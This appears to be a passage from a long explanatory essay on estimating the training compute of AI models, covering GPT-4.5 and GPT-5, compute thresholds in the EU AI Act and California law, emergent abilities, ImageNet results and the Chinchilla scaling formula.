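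A reasonable range for Grok 4's training compute is therefore 1.3 to 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with the published figure at the top. The long-run trend hardly depends on which estimate in this range is used. If utilisation was 30%, Grok 4's training compute falls from 1.1 billion to about 560 million times AlexNet's, but the yearly growth factor between the two models falls only from 5.1 to 4.8.

### Four kinds of evidence about GPT-4.5

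GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a good test of the other methods because several of them apply to it.

For the hardware method, Epoch AI estimates that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Both ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles. Their geometric means, with a utilisation of 23% (the geometric mean of 15% and 35%), give a total of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The three low values give 4.6 × 10^25 and the three high values give 4.9 × 10^26, but the three estimates are unlikely to all be too low or all too high. If their errors are independent and the utilisation range also covers 80% of the possibilities, the 80% range for the total is about 7.5 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^26.

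A second estimate comes from staff remarks. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" and needed more compute than one cluster could provide, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. If he meant ten times GPT-4's compute, the target was 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but the compute actually used may have been different.

Other remarks give a cost, which an estimator can convert into compute. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, a dollar buys 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP, slightly more than AlexNet's training run used. Anthropic indicated that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and $30 million would buy 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at that rate. Epoch AI estimates that the model used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

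Prices are weaker evidence of training compute. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for the earlier GPT-4o. The compute needed to run a model is proportional to its active parameters, so prices 10 to 15 times higher suggest a model 10 to 15 times larger. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, training GPT-4.5 would have taken 10 to 15 times the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP estimated for GPT-4o. But OpenAI can set any profit margin, and developers often train smaller models on extra text, which would make the ratio of training compute smaller than the ratio of sizes.

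The speed of a service is also a clue to the model's size, because the chips have to read the active parameters from memory to generate each token. PaLM's parameters take up about 1.1 trillion bytes as 16-bit numbers, so a machine that reads 50 trillion bytes a second could produce at most about 46 tokens a second for one user. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a faster service uses a smaller model, more hardware, numbers with fewer bits or speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large one checks them together.

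The last method estimates compute from test scores. For each benchmark (a standard set of test questions), Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. To estimate another model's compute, it finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median. Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

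| Evidence about GPT-4.5 | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Reported cluster and duration | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Staff remark about a tenfold jump | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Price compared with GPT-4o | 3.8 to 5.7 × 10^26 |
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 |

The first two rows agree well, and the best guess seems to be between 1 and 3 × 10^26. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25, which appears to come from benchmark scores. That figure is probably too low because GPT-4.5 scored worse than expected for a model with its compute. For models trained unusually efficiently, benchmark scores lead to estimates that are too high.

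Benchmark-based estimates also can't show how much the extra compute improved capability, because they are derived by assuming a relationship between compute and capability. Epoch AI tells its users to exclude these estimates from any study of that relationship.

### How Epoch AI grades its estimates

Epoch AI grades its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", which correspond to 90% confidence intervals extending a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either side of the estimate. An estimate for a language model can still be "confident" if only the utilisation is guessed. Further ambiguity lowers the grade to "likely", and estimates that depend almost entirely on guessed hardware and training time are usually "speculative". Each model gets a single grade for its compute, parameters and training data, based on the most uncertain figure in its record. A model whose compute is well documented can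 therefore get a poor grade because its parameter count is uncertain.

Epoch AI's guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, because the hardware and duration came from second-hand reports. Taken literally, the "speculative" grade puts GPT-4 between 6.8 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, from roughly Gopher's level to above Grok 4's. Few people doubt that GPT-4 used more compute than PaLM, so the grade looks too cautious. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses different labels, calling the GPT-4 estimate "low-precision" and the Grok 3 estimate "high-precision". The Grok 3 label seems generous, since that estimate depends partly on statements from xAI and Musk.

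### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to the news site Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

The argument depends on post-training, the stage after pre-training in which developers improve a model's answers. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it was far cheaper because post-training used so little compute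 to begin with. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new methods allowed a developer to cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer who spends $2 million on post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training to match the performance that had taken $200 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget.

The new methods allowed OpenAI to use less compute, and Epoch AI thinks it did so because it lacked the time to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Larger models make every post-training experiment slower and more expensive, good post-training data takes time to build, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

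The conclusion is probably right, but the evidence is indirect. OpenAI has not published the total training compute for either model, and Epoch AI says its estimate of a tenfold saving is rough, rests on limited data, and varies with the benchmark.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern in which the model with the best results was often not the one trained with the most compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. A series of record-setting runs is therefore a poorer guide to progress than it was when PaLM came out.

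### The closed models of 2026

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The little that is known about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, supports this.

OpenAI said only that it had used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, added that they were from the Grace Blackwell generation. Soha took his post to mean 100,000 complete systems of 72 chips each. That can't be right, because 100,000 systems would need about 14 gigawatts, while all of OpenAI's computing used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 14-gigawatt figure assumes that each system uses about 140 kilowatts, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs*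 (2026).

Infobae says that training lasted 90 to 120 days but doesn't name a source. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. For 100,000 chips, 90 days at 30% utilisation gives 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and 120 days at 50% gives 1.3 × 10^27. The New York Times estimate of nearly 10^27 that Parekh relayed falls inside this range, though the two estimates may not be independent. Using 8-bit arithmetic could raise the total, and long stretches of reinforcement learning could lower it. Infobae's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion multiplies the same chips and days by a rental price, so it adds no further evidence.

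There is less evidence about the other closed models of 2026. Some guesses for Anthropic's Mythos 5 are slightly above 10^27 FLOP, but they depend on assumptions about how much hardware the company had.

### Why the quantity has become less clear

Nearly all of PaLM's training compute went into one long run of next-token prediction. Now, even a developer with complete records would have to decide what to count as training compute.

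In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. For a model with N active parameters, writing a token takes about 2N FLOP and learning from it takes about 6N. Writing therefore accounts for a quarter of the total compute if the developer trains on every attempt, and more than half if it trains on only one in four. AlphaGo Zero likewise used compute to generate its self-play games as well as to learn from them.

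Reinforcement learning's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours or FLOP. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text. At the midpoints of its utilisation ranges for the two stages, a model trained for equal chip-time on pre-training and reinforcement learning would have used a third of its FLOP on reinforcement learning.

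Few developers publish how they split compute between pre-training and post-training. The old ratio of 100 to 1 puts post-training at about 1% of the total. For the reasoning models that OpenAI built on GPT-4o and its smaller version, Epoch AI assumes that the additional training took 1% to 30% of the base model's compute, a range that shows how little outsiders know. xAI claimed to have used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information (*Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*). Epoch AI's totals are 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 and 5.0 × 10^26 for Grok 4. If both models used the same amount of compute for pre-training, those totals would imply that reinforcement learning took 1% of Grok 3's compute and 9% of Grok 4's. But the gap between the totals is much smaller than the error in either, so these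 shares are only an illustration.

Epoch AI cites one estimate that the compute used for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months. Growth at the same rate would then increase total training compute almost as fast, so Epoch AI didn't expect it to continue for much more than a year.

Synthetic data complicates the total further, since generating the text can take far more compute than training on it.

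Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model of PaLM's size that wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning would use about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP on one answer, and 44 such answers would use about as much compute as AlexNet's training run. Two models with equal training compute can now perform very differently because one reasons for longer. For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their test scores.

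No one has published separate costs for long reasoning and ordinary answers. According to Epoch AI's reading of leaked figures, OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on running its models in 2024 and $5 billion on research and training. Running the models made up about a quarter of that total, before reasoning models were widely used.

### What the law counts

Some lawmakers use training compute as a trigger for regulation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

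Under the Act's preamble, training compute covers everything meant to improve the model before release, including pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, so it includes reinforcement learning but not the compute used to answer users. Counting synthetic data can put a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer uses a model of PaLM's size to write 10 trillion tokens and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. The training takes only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but writing the text takes 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold by itself.

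The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either of the two basic methods and an error of up to 30%. They also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model that generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

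California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. A model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train would cross the threshold after another 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue for leaving out the compute used to generate it. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

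The estimates for GPT-4.5 show why outsiders can't enforce such thresholds alone. All of them are above the European threshold, but the benchmark estimate is below California's and the hardware estimate is above it. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 22 models that it believed were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, though it could not rule out that they were above that level. Only someone with the developer's records could realistically meet an error limit of 30%.

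### The dispute over thresholds

Supporters of compute thresholds point out that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test. High compute is also expensive, so a threshold spares universities and small companies. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because it correlates with benchmark scores.

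Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued against using compute thresholds to govern AI in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her main objection is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small recent models often beat large older ones, and better data, fine-tuning and longer reasoning can improve a model with little or no extra training compute. She also thinks nobody has justified the specific thresholds in the laws, since researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

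She notes that Llama 3 8B, from 2024, outperforms Falcon 180B, from 2023, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The difference in training compute is only about fivefold, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. That is still a large gap within a year, but the comparison is much less damaging to a law that counts FLOP than to one that counts parameters.

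GPT-5 is better evidence for her side. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI replaced GPT-4.5 with a more capable model that used less training compute, and GPT-5 might have used less than 10^26 FLOP. A California regulator relying only on that threshold could have had to supervise the weaker model and ignore the stronger one.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to objections of this kind in 2024 by arguing that compute should only be a first filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to examine, then decide what developers have to do based on tests of those models. The AI Act partly works this way, because the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. This answers the complaint that compute measures risk badly, as long as regulators also examine models below the threshold, but they could still miss a dangerous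 small model.

A fixed threshold will also cover more models each year. Grok 3 was the first in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, about 30 notable models exceed that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though its other scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528. Hooker suggests a threshold that moves, such as one covering a fixed percentage of the models released each year. That would keep the number manageable, but next year's threshold could exempt a model just as dangerous as one covered this year. If better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, a regulator worried about that ability would have to lower the threshold, while one with limited staff would have to raise it.

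## Measuring what the extra compute bought

Laws that use FLOP counts rest on the assumption that more compute means more ability. The compute ratio between AlexNet and PaLM cannot show how much more, because the two systems share no task. AlexNet cannot process text and PaLM cannot take images as input, so it is meaningless to call PaLM "five million times as able" as AlexNet. To measure the effect of extra compute, we have to hold the task, the training recipe or the measure of error constant.

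### ImageNet error from AlexNet to ViT-G/14

Researchers kept using ImageNet long after 2012, so it offers a fixed task for comparing networks. The usual measure is top-1 error, the share of test photographs for which the network's first guess is wrong. A single AlexNet network had an error of about 41%. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) reported a then-record 9.55% for ViT-G/14, a Google network with nearly two billion parameters.

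ViT-G/14 is a vision transformer. It cuts a picture into small squares and processes them as tokens with attention, much as PaLM processes text. The letter in the name is the size of the network (B, L, H, G, from small to large), and the number is the width of each square in pixels. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) lists the accuracy and pre-training compute of several smaller vision transformers, which fall between the two endpoints.

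| Network | Pictures in the main training set | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.2 million | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 | 41% |
| ViT-B/32 | 300 million | 5.5 × 10^19 | 120 | 19.3% |
| ViT-L/32 | 300 million | 2.0 × 10^20 | 420 | 15.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 300 million | 1.6 × 10^21 | 3,300 | 12.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | 300 million | 4.3 × 10^21 | 9,100 | 11.9% |
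| ViT-G/14 | 3 billion | 5.8 × 10^22 (estimate) | 120,000 | 9.6% |

Compute grew about 120,000-fold and the error fell by a factor of 4.3. On average, each tenfold increase in compute removed about a quarter of the remaining errors. That share falls down the table, from 31% between AlexNet and ViT-B/32 to 22% between ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14 and 18% on the last step.

Compute does not account for all of this, because the training data changed even more visibly than the network. Google trained ViT-G/14 first on nearly 3 billion images from a private collection, about 2,500 times as many as in AlexNet's training set, and then on ImageNet. A partly automatic process labeled the private collection from a list of about 30,000 labels, and many of the labels it chose were wrong. By the rule of six, 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP is enough for roughly six passes through that collection.

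Extra compute helped when the network and the dataset grew with it. Without the extra pictures, the larger networks would have been a poor use of compute. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* reports that when pre-trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-L/16 had an error of 23.5%, slightly worse than the 22.1% of the smaller ViT-B/16. Zhai and colleagues saw the same limit in a harder test that gave each network only ten labelled photographs per category. When ViT-L/16 was pre-trained on 30 million pictures, its error stopped falling at 27%, however long it trained, but it reached 19% with a larger collection. Their smallest networks gained nothing from more data.

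Network design changed along with the amount of compute. In the 2020 comparison, a convolutional network needed about twice as much compute as ViT-L/16 to reach nearly the same error.

ImageNet also has a ceiling, which makes late progress look smaller than it may be. Zhai and colleagues fitted their results with

E = a(C + d)^−b + c

where E is the error, C is the training compute and the other letters are constants. The constant d matters only for tiny networks, which get some photographs right by luck. The constant c is an error that no amount of compute removes, partly because some of ImageNet's labels are wrong or because a photograph shows several things at once. On a version with corrected labels, ViT-G/14 scored 90.81% and ViT-H/14 scored 90.72%, almost a tie despite a fourteenfold difference in compute. On ImageNet-v2, a newer set of test photographs, ViT-G/14 was wrong 16.7% of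 the time, so the task of recognising objects was less finished than the original test suggests.

### PaLM at three sizes

A cleaner experiment changes the scale and keeps the training method nearly fixed. Google trained PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each time on 780 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives the training compute for all three. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), a paper about Meta's language models, includes many of the PaLM models' scores for comparison.

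| | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25.4 | 53.7 | 69.3 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 4.1 | 33.0 | 56.5 |
| MATH (harder school mathematics) | 1.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 3.6 | 15.9 | 26.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 5.0 | 21.4 | 36.8 |
| Natural Questions (facts, 64 examples given) | 14.6 | 27.6 | 39.6 |
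| RACE-middle (reading comprehension) | 57.9 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| RACE-high (reading comprehension) | 42.3 | 47.5 | 49.1 |
| Average of the eight scores | 19.3 | 33.5 | 44.3 |

All scores are percentages. The average rose by 14 points on the first step, which took 7.8 times as much compute, and by 11 on the second, which took 8.7 times as much. An average of such different tests has no natural meaning, but the pattern holds for the individual tests except MATH, which gained more on the second step.

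The gains varied widely between benchmarks. Using 68 times as much compute raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from almost none to more than half, but raised the RACE-high score by only seven points. On MMLU, which offers four answers to each question, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.4%, about what guessing would give, while the 62-billion-parameter model got more than half right.

Google also trained a version of the middle model for longer. It scored 23.7% on HumanEval, closing three quarters of the gap to the 540-billion-parameter model with no extra parameters. The longer training made no difference on some tests of common sense. Google may therefore have made PaLM too large for the amount of text it used, and the scaling law below supports this possibility.

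BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from researchers in many fields, shows how often performance jumped. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of these tasks by how scores changed with scale. The counts below come from their lists.

| How scores changed with scale | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 | 28% |
| Stayed near chance until GPT-3 or LaMDA, then jumped | 25 | 12% |
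| Stayed near chance until one of the PaLM models, then jumped | 42 | 20% |
| Stayed near chance for every model | 45 | 21% |
| Other, such as noisy results or scores that fell | 40 | 19% |

Of the 42 tasks on which performance jumped with PaLM, 14 had already jumped at 62 billion parameters. The step to 540 billion seems to have produced the jump on the other 28, or 13% of all the tasks. This share is approximate because two of the researchers sorted the tasks by eye. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), a later paper that Wei and his co-author Yi Tay also worked on, uses 21 hard tasks, most of them chosen because PaLM's scores were flat at the two smaller sizes and then jumped at the largest. At least nine of the 28 are among those 21, but this is not independent confirmation, because Wei's own criterion inspired the one used to choose them.

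### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The score stays near chance while compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then climbs steeply, so nobody could have predicted the climb from the smaller models' scores. Three-digit addition appeared in the GPT-3 family at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and four- and five-digit addition only at 3.1 × 10^23.

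Their best example is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected this was because it reads text in only one direction, and suggested trying a network that reads both ways. PaLM also reads in one direction, but at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP it clearly beat chance. The improvement seems to have come from scale, or something else in PaLM's training, rather than the direction of reading.

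Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". For example, suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 60% to 80%, 90% and then 95%, and the tokens are independent, the score rises from 0.6% to 11%, 35% and 60%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero at first and then climbs quickly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a chart from the 2023 paper in which a jump disappears when a smoother score is used.

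The same thing can happen when an answer is a single token. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) models a pass-or-fail test as

A = P(Z > τ)

where Z is a hidden measure of how good the model's answer is, τ is the pass mark and A is the share of questions it passes. If Z follows a bell curve whose average rises by one standard deviation at a time, from three below the pass mark to one above it, the pass rate goes 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50%, 84%. Mixing easy and hard questions can produce a false threshold too.

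Wei and colleagues had already tested part of this explanation in 2022. For six of the emergent tasks, they measured how much probability the LaMDA models gave to the correct answer. That probability rose steadily even among small models whose scores were no better than chance, as Schaeffer's account predicts. But on three tasks where the model writes its answer, scores that give partial credit showed the same jump as exact matching. The jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where small errors can't build up over a long answer.

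*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, is the most direct test of the multiple-choice case. They took models at many points during training and scored them on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. They measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices. Guessing, with 25% on each of four choices, gives a Brier score of 0.75. By all three measures, the models did no better than guessing until their loss (their average error in predicting text) fell below a certain value, and then they improved. The last two measures are smooth, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have created the jump. Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by loss instead of by size.

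*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that chance also plays a part. Models with the same data and settings can follow different curves, some with a jump and others straight, if they start from different random numbers. As models grow, the probability that a run learns the skill rises smoothly, but any single run either learns it or doesn't. The experiments used toy models and language models with some parameters reset to random values, because training many large models would cost too much. If the result carries over to large models, some of PaLM's 28 jumps could be due to luck, since the comparison has only one run of each size.

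Schaeffer's explanation probably accounts for most of the jumps in arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers. It explains the jumps on multiple-choice tasks less well. Even where it is right, the jump in usefulness is real, because a user who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from wrong answers that are getting closer.

The amount of compute at which an ability appears also varies between models. PaLM 62B beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA had not, although it was trained with slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA's largest model. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training text and a better model design may explain the difference.

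### The Chinchilla formula

Loss is the measure researchers can predict best. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens in a text. A loss of 1.95 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

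L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the penalty for having a network of limited size. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. Adding parameters reduces only the first penalty and adding text reduces only the second.

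In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked the constants in the 2022 formula. They could not get the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart. The formula fitted these runs badly. Rounding explained much of the mismatch, since rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The rest came from a setting in the fitting software that made it stop too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed.

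| Constant | Published in 2022 | Refitted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

With the refitted constants, the predicted loss for PaLM is

1.817 + 482.01/(540 × 10^9)^0.3478 + 2,085.43/(780 × 10^9)^0.3658 = 1.817 + 0.040 + 0.093 = 1.950

The data penalty is more than twice the size penalty, so PaLM had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. It was trained on 1.4 tokens per parameter. For the same compute, the formula predicts the lowest loss, 1.938, for a model with about 154 billion parameters and 2.7 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter.

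| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split of AlexNet's compute | 55 million | 1.4 billion | 4.7 × 10^17 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| PaLM 8B | 8 billion | 780 billion | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.084 | 0.266 |
| PaLM 62B | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1.995 | 0.178 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10^23 | 1.974 | 0.157 |
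| PaLM 540B | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.950 | 0.133 |
| Best split of PaLM's compute | 154 billion | 2.7 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.938 | 0.121 |

Even a difference of 0.012 in loss takes a lot of compute to obtain. A well-proportioned model could match PaLM's predicted loss with about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so by this formula about 40% of PaLM's compute was wasted. The gap is larger with the 2022 constants, which give a predicted loss of 1.924 for PaLM and 1.882 for the best split, with only 63 billion parameters and 6.7 trillion tokens. The refit is more believable because it agrees with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used, both of which give about 20 tokens per parameter. By one of those methods, a model with 520 billion parameters, slightly fewer than PaLM has, should be trained on 11 trillion tokens, which would take about 14 times PaLM's compute.

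The top row of the table comes closest to putting AlexNet's compute and PaLM's on a common scale. A language model trained with AlexNet's budget would have about as many parameters as AlexNet and would typically give the right token a probability of 2.4%, compared with 14% for PaLM. By this measure, five million times the compute reduced the avoidable part of the loss by a factor of 14. The comparison is hypothetical because transformers did not exist in 2012, and the small model is slightly outside the range that Hoffmann's team tested.

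PaLM lies much further outside the fitted range, with over 30 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit. Google also used different text and a different tokenizer, so 1.950 is not a forecast of the loss Google measured. The formula is better for comparing ways to divide a compute budget than for predicting any one model's loss.

### Chinchilla against PaLM

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their finding by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, which Chinchilla passed 15 months early.

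PaLM used 4.4 times as much compute as Chinchilla and scored 69.3%, only 1.7 points higher. Within the PaLM family, 8.7 times as much compute had raised the score by nearly 16 points. The formula predicts a small advantage for PaLM over Chinchilla, and the advantage was also modest on most other tests, such as PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning (82.3% against 81.8%), and Natural Questions (39.6% against 35.5%).

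Meta's LLaMA-65B supports the same conclusion. By the rule of six, its training took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, 22% of PaLM's total, and it beat PaLM on MATH and on most of the common-sense tests that Touvron and colleagues report. It scored a few points below both PaLM and Chinchilla on MMLU. Touvron and colleagues think this is because it was trained on far fewer books and academic papers, 177 gigabytes against up to 2 terabytes.

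Scores from different developers need to be compared carefully, because the way the questions are asked can affect a score more than the model does. On RACE-high, Chinchilla's published score is 82.3% and PaLM's is 49.1%. But Chinchilla's prompts included worked examples and PaLM's did not, and the two teams also seem to have used different formats, so the 33-point gap can't be attributed to the models alone.

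### Steady loss, uneven scores and rising costs

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular test. A model can lower its loss by getting slightly better at predicting punctuation, names and common phrases. A benchmark measures a narrow skill, often with a pass mark, so the same small fall in loss can move one score by 20 points and leave another unchanged.

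Suppose that each GSM8K problem takes four independent steps, all of which must be right. PaLM's scores of 4.1%, 33.0% and 56.5% would then correspond to getting 45%, 76% and 87% of the individual steps right. Under these assumptions, a model that gets almost half the steps right still fails 24 problems out of 25. MATH problems are harder and usually longer, which may be why PaLM's scores on them had barely begun to rise.

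Training data can also change a model's score on one benchmark without much changing its general ability. The smallest Minerva model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1% on MATH after extra training on mathematical text. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 8.8%, though it was trained with 68 times the compute the smaller model had used before that extra training.

The exponents in the Chinchilla formula determine how much compute further gains require. If a developer always divides compute optimally between model size and training data, the loss above E is proportional to C^−0.178, where C is the training compute. Ten times as much compute reduces the loss above E by about a third, and halving it takes about 49 times as much.

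Equal gains therefore take more compute each time. Starting from the best split of PaLM's compute, lowering the loss by 0.04 takes about 10 times as much compute. Lowering it by another 0.04 takes a further increase of about 46-fold. A third step of the same size would bring the loss almost to E and, according to the formula, would require an impractical amount of compute. Abilities need not level off in the same way, because a small fall in loss may be enough for a model to pass a difficult task, though the effect depends on the task.

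### How well compute predicts scores now

Newer models score far higher than PaLM and Chinchilla, but researchers still want to know whether a model's training compute predicts its score. Recent work lets them answer this more precisely than the charts of 2022 did.

The older approach predicts the loss from compute and then the benchmark score from the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips the middle step and fits accuracy directly to training FLOP. It concludes that benchmark accuracy scales predictably with compute. This helps a developer who trains a series of small models in the same way predict how a large one will perform, but it doesn't imply that an outsider can predict a model's score from its training FLOP.

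Models trained with similar amounts of compute differ widely in reasoning, following instructions and answering specialist questions, partly because developers do different things after pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the score a developer can realistically hope to reach with a given pre-training budget. It finds that this score follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off near the top.

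The shape of that curve explains much of the earlier evidence. If a tenfold increase in compute raises a test score from 50% to 75% of the possible range, then on a standard S-curve the next tenfold increase raises it to 90% and the one after that to 96%. A single benchmark can therefore distinguish models over only a few orders of magnitude of compute. PaLM 8B scored about the same as random guessing on MMLU, and ViT-G/14 and ViT-H/14 scored nearly the same on ImageNet once ImageNet's labels were corrected.

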